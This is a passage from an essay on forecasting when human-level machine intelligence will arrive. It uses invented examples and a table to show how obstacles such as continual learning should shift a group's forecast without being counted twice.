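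The list may also be incomplete, or include problems that don't need to be solved for HLMI, and the model can't be used to test either possibility. Its dates are too late if workarounds make two of the six problems irrelevant, and too early if robots are still too expensive once all six are solved.

### Counting an obstacle twice

Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2061 and has already allowed for the time it will take to solve continual learning. A critic then points out that continual learning is unsolved. The forecaster has learned nothing new and should keep the same date, because moving it to 2081 would count the same delay twice.

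An obstacle should change a group's forecast only to the extent that its members overlooked it. In another invented example, everyone in a group gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, with a constant yearly chance from 2026 onward if it has not already arrived. Accounting for an obstacle adds 20 years to the forecast date of each member who overlooked it. The table averages the members' corrected curves, as the AI Impacts surveys do.

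| Share of forecasters who overlooked the obstacle | Group's 50% year | Chance by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2061 | 49% |
| A quarter | 2067 | 43% |
| Half | 2072 | 37% |
| Three quarters | 2077 | 30% |
| All | 2081 | 24% |

A critic who adds the full 20 years assumes that nobody in the group had thought of the problem. That is unlikely for the obstacles critics usually name, because AI researchers discovered and described most of them.

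Even 20 years may be too much to add, because an obstacle that takes 20 years to solve delays HLMI by that long only if all other work has to wait for it. Suppose researchers work on it alongside everything else, and that it takes 20 years on average, with the same chance of a solution each year. The group's date would then move by about seven years, to 2068, if every forecaster had overlooked the obstacle, and by four years if half had.

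There is only indirect evidence of how many forecasters overlooked a particular obstacle. Hadshar quotes one team in the 2022 forecasting tournament that thought some bottlenecks would probably persist despite more computing power and data, but that AI might not have to overcome all of them to meet the question's definition. The correction should be close to zero for forecasters like these. It could be larger for the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, who gave far later dates when they had to name a job that would be hard to automate before giving a date.

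Forecasters can also account for an obstacle but underestimate how long it will last. Someone who allowed five years for solving continual learning should forecast a later date if a critic shows that fifteen is more realistic. Showing this takes evidence about how long the problem will last, such as failed attempts or a proof that a popular method cannot work, because the forecaster already knows that the problem exists.

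Optimists can make the same mistake with good news. In the version of the six-obstacle model where researchers work on all the problems at once, they should solve just under four by 2036. If they have solved four by then, the 50% year stays at 2048, however impressive the solutions look. If they have solved five, it moves to 2043, and if they have solved none, it moves to 2058.
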